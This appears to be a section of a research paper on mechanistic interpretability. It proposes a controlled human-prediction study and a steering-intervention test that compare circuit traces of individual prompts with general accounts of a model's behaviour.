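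### How to compare the two directly

WASD compares two ways of choosing neurons, and neither the detectors nor the steering methods test whether an explanation helps anyone understand a model. A direct comparison would give people, or language models acting in their place, one kind of explanation and score their predictions about inputs they haven't seen. It could work like this:

1. Choose a model and several tasks. For each task, prepare traces of a few prompts and a general account drawn from many prompts, with equal computing time and descriptions of equal length.
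2. Assign each participant at random to receive the traces, the general account, both, or only the prompts and outputs. Give a fifth group traces from an unrelated task, to check whether people are merely encouraged by seeing a diagram.
3. Ask every group what the model will do on the original prompts with a part removed, on new prompts in the same template, and on new wordings.
4. Ask for probabilities as well as answers, and penalise confident mistakes.

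The group that sees only prompts and outputs is essential, because people can often guess what a model will do without looking inside it. The questions should include many on which the obvious guess is wrong, such as IOI sentences that repeat both names. Reliably detecting a rise from 65% to 75% correct would take about 330 independent answers per group, and answers from the same person or about the same prompt are not fully independent.

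To test control of behaviour, researchers would use each explanation to choose the same number of components to intervene on. They would put the same effort into tuning the strength of each intervention, test it on prompts not used to find the components, and measure the damage to the model's other abilities. For comparison, they would also test interventions on random components and a plain steering vector.

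If traces helped most with removals on the original prompts and general accounts with new wordings, each kind of explanation would suit a different question, as pluralists expect. If the general account won on all three types of question, there would be little reason to give people traces for prediction, though tracing might still be the easiest way to find the general account. If people given both kinds did no better than people given only one, the two kinds would overlap more than either side claims.
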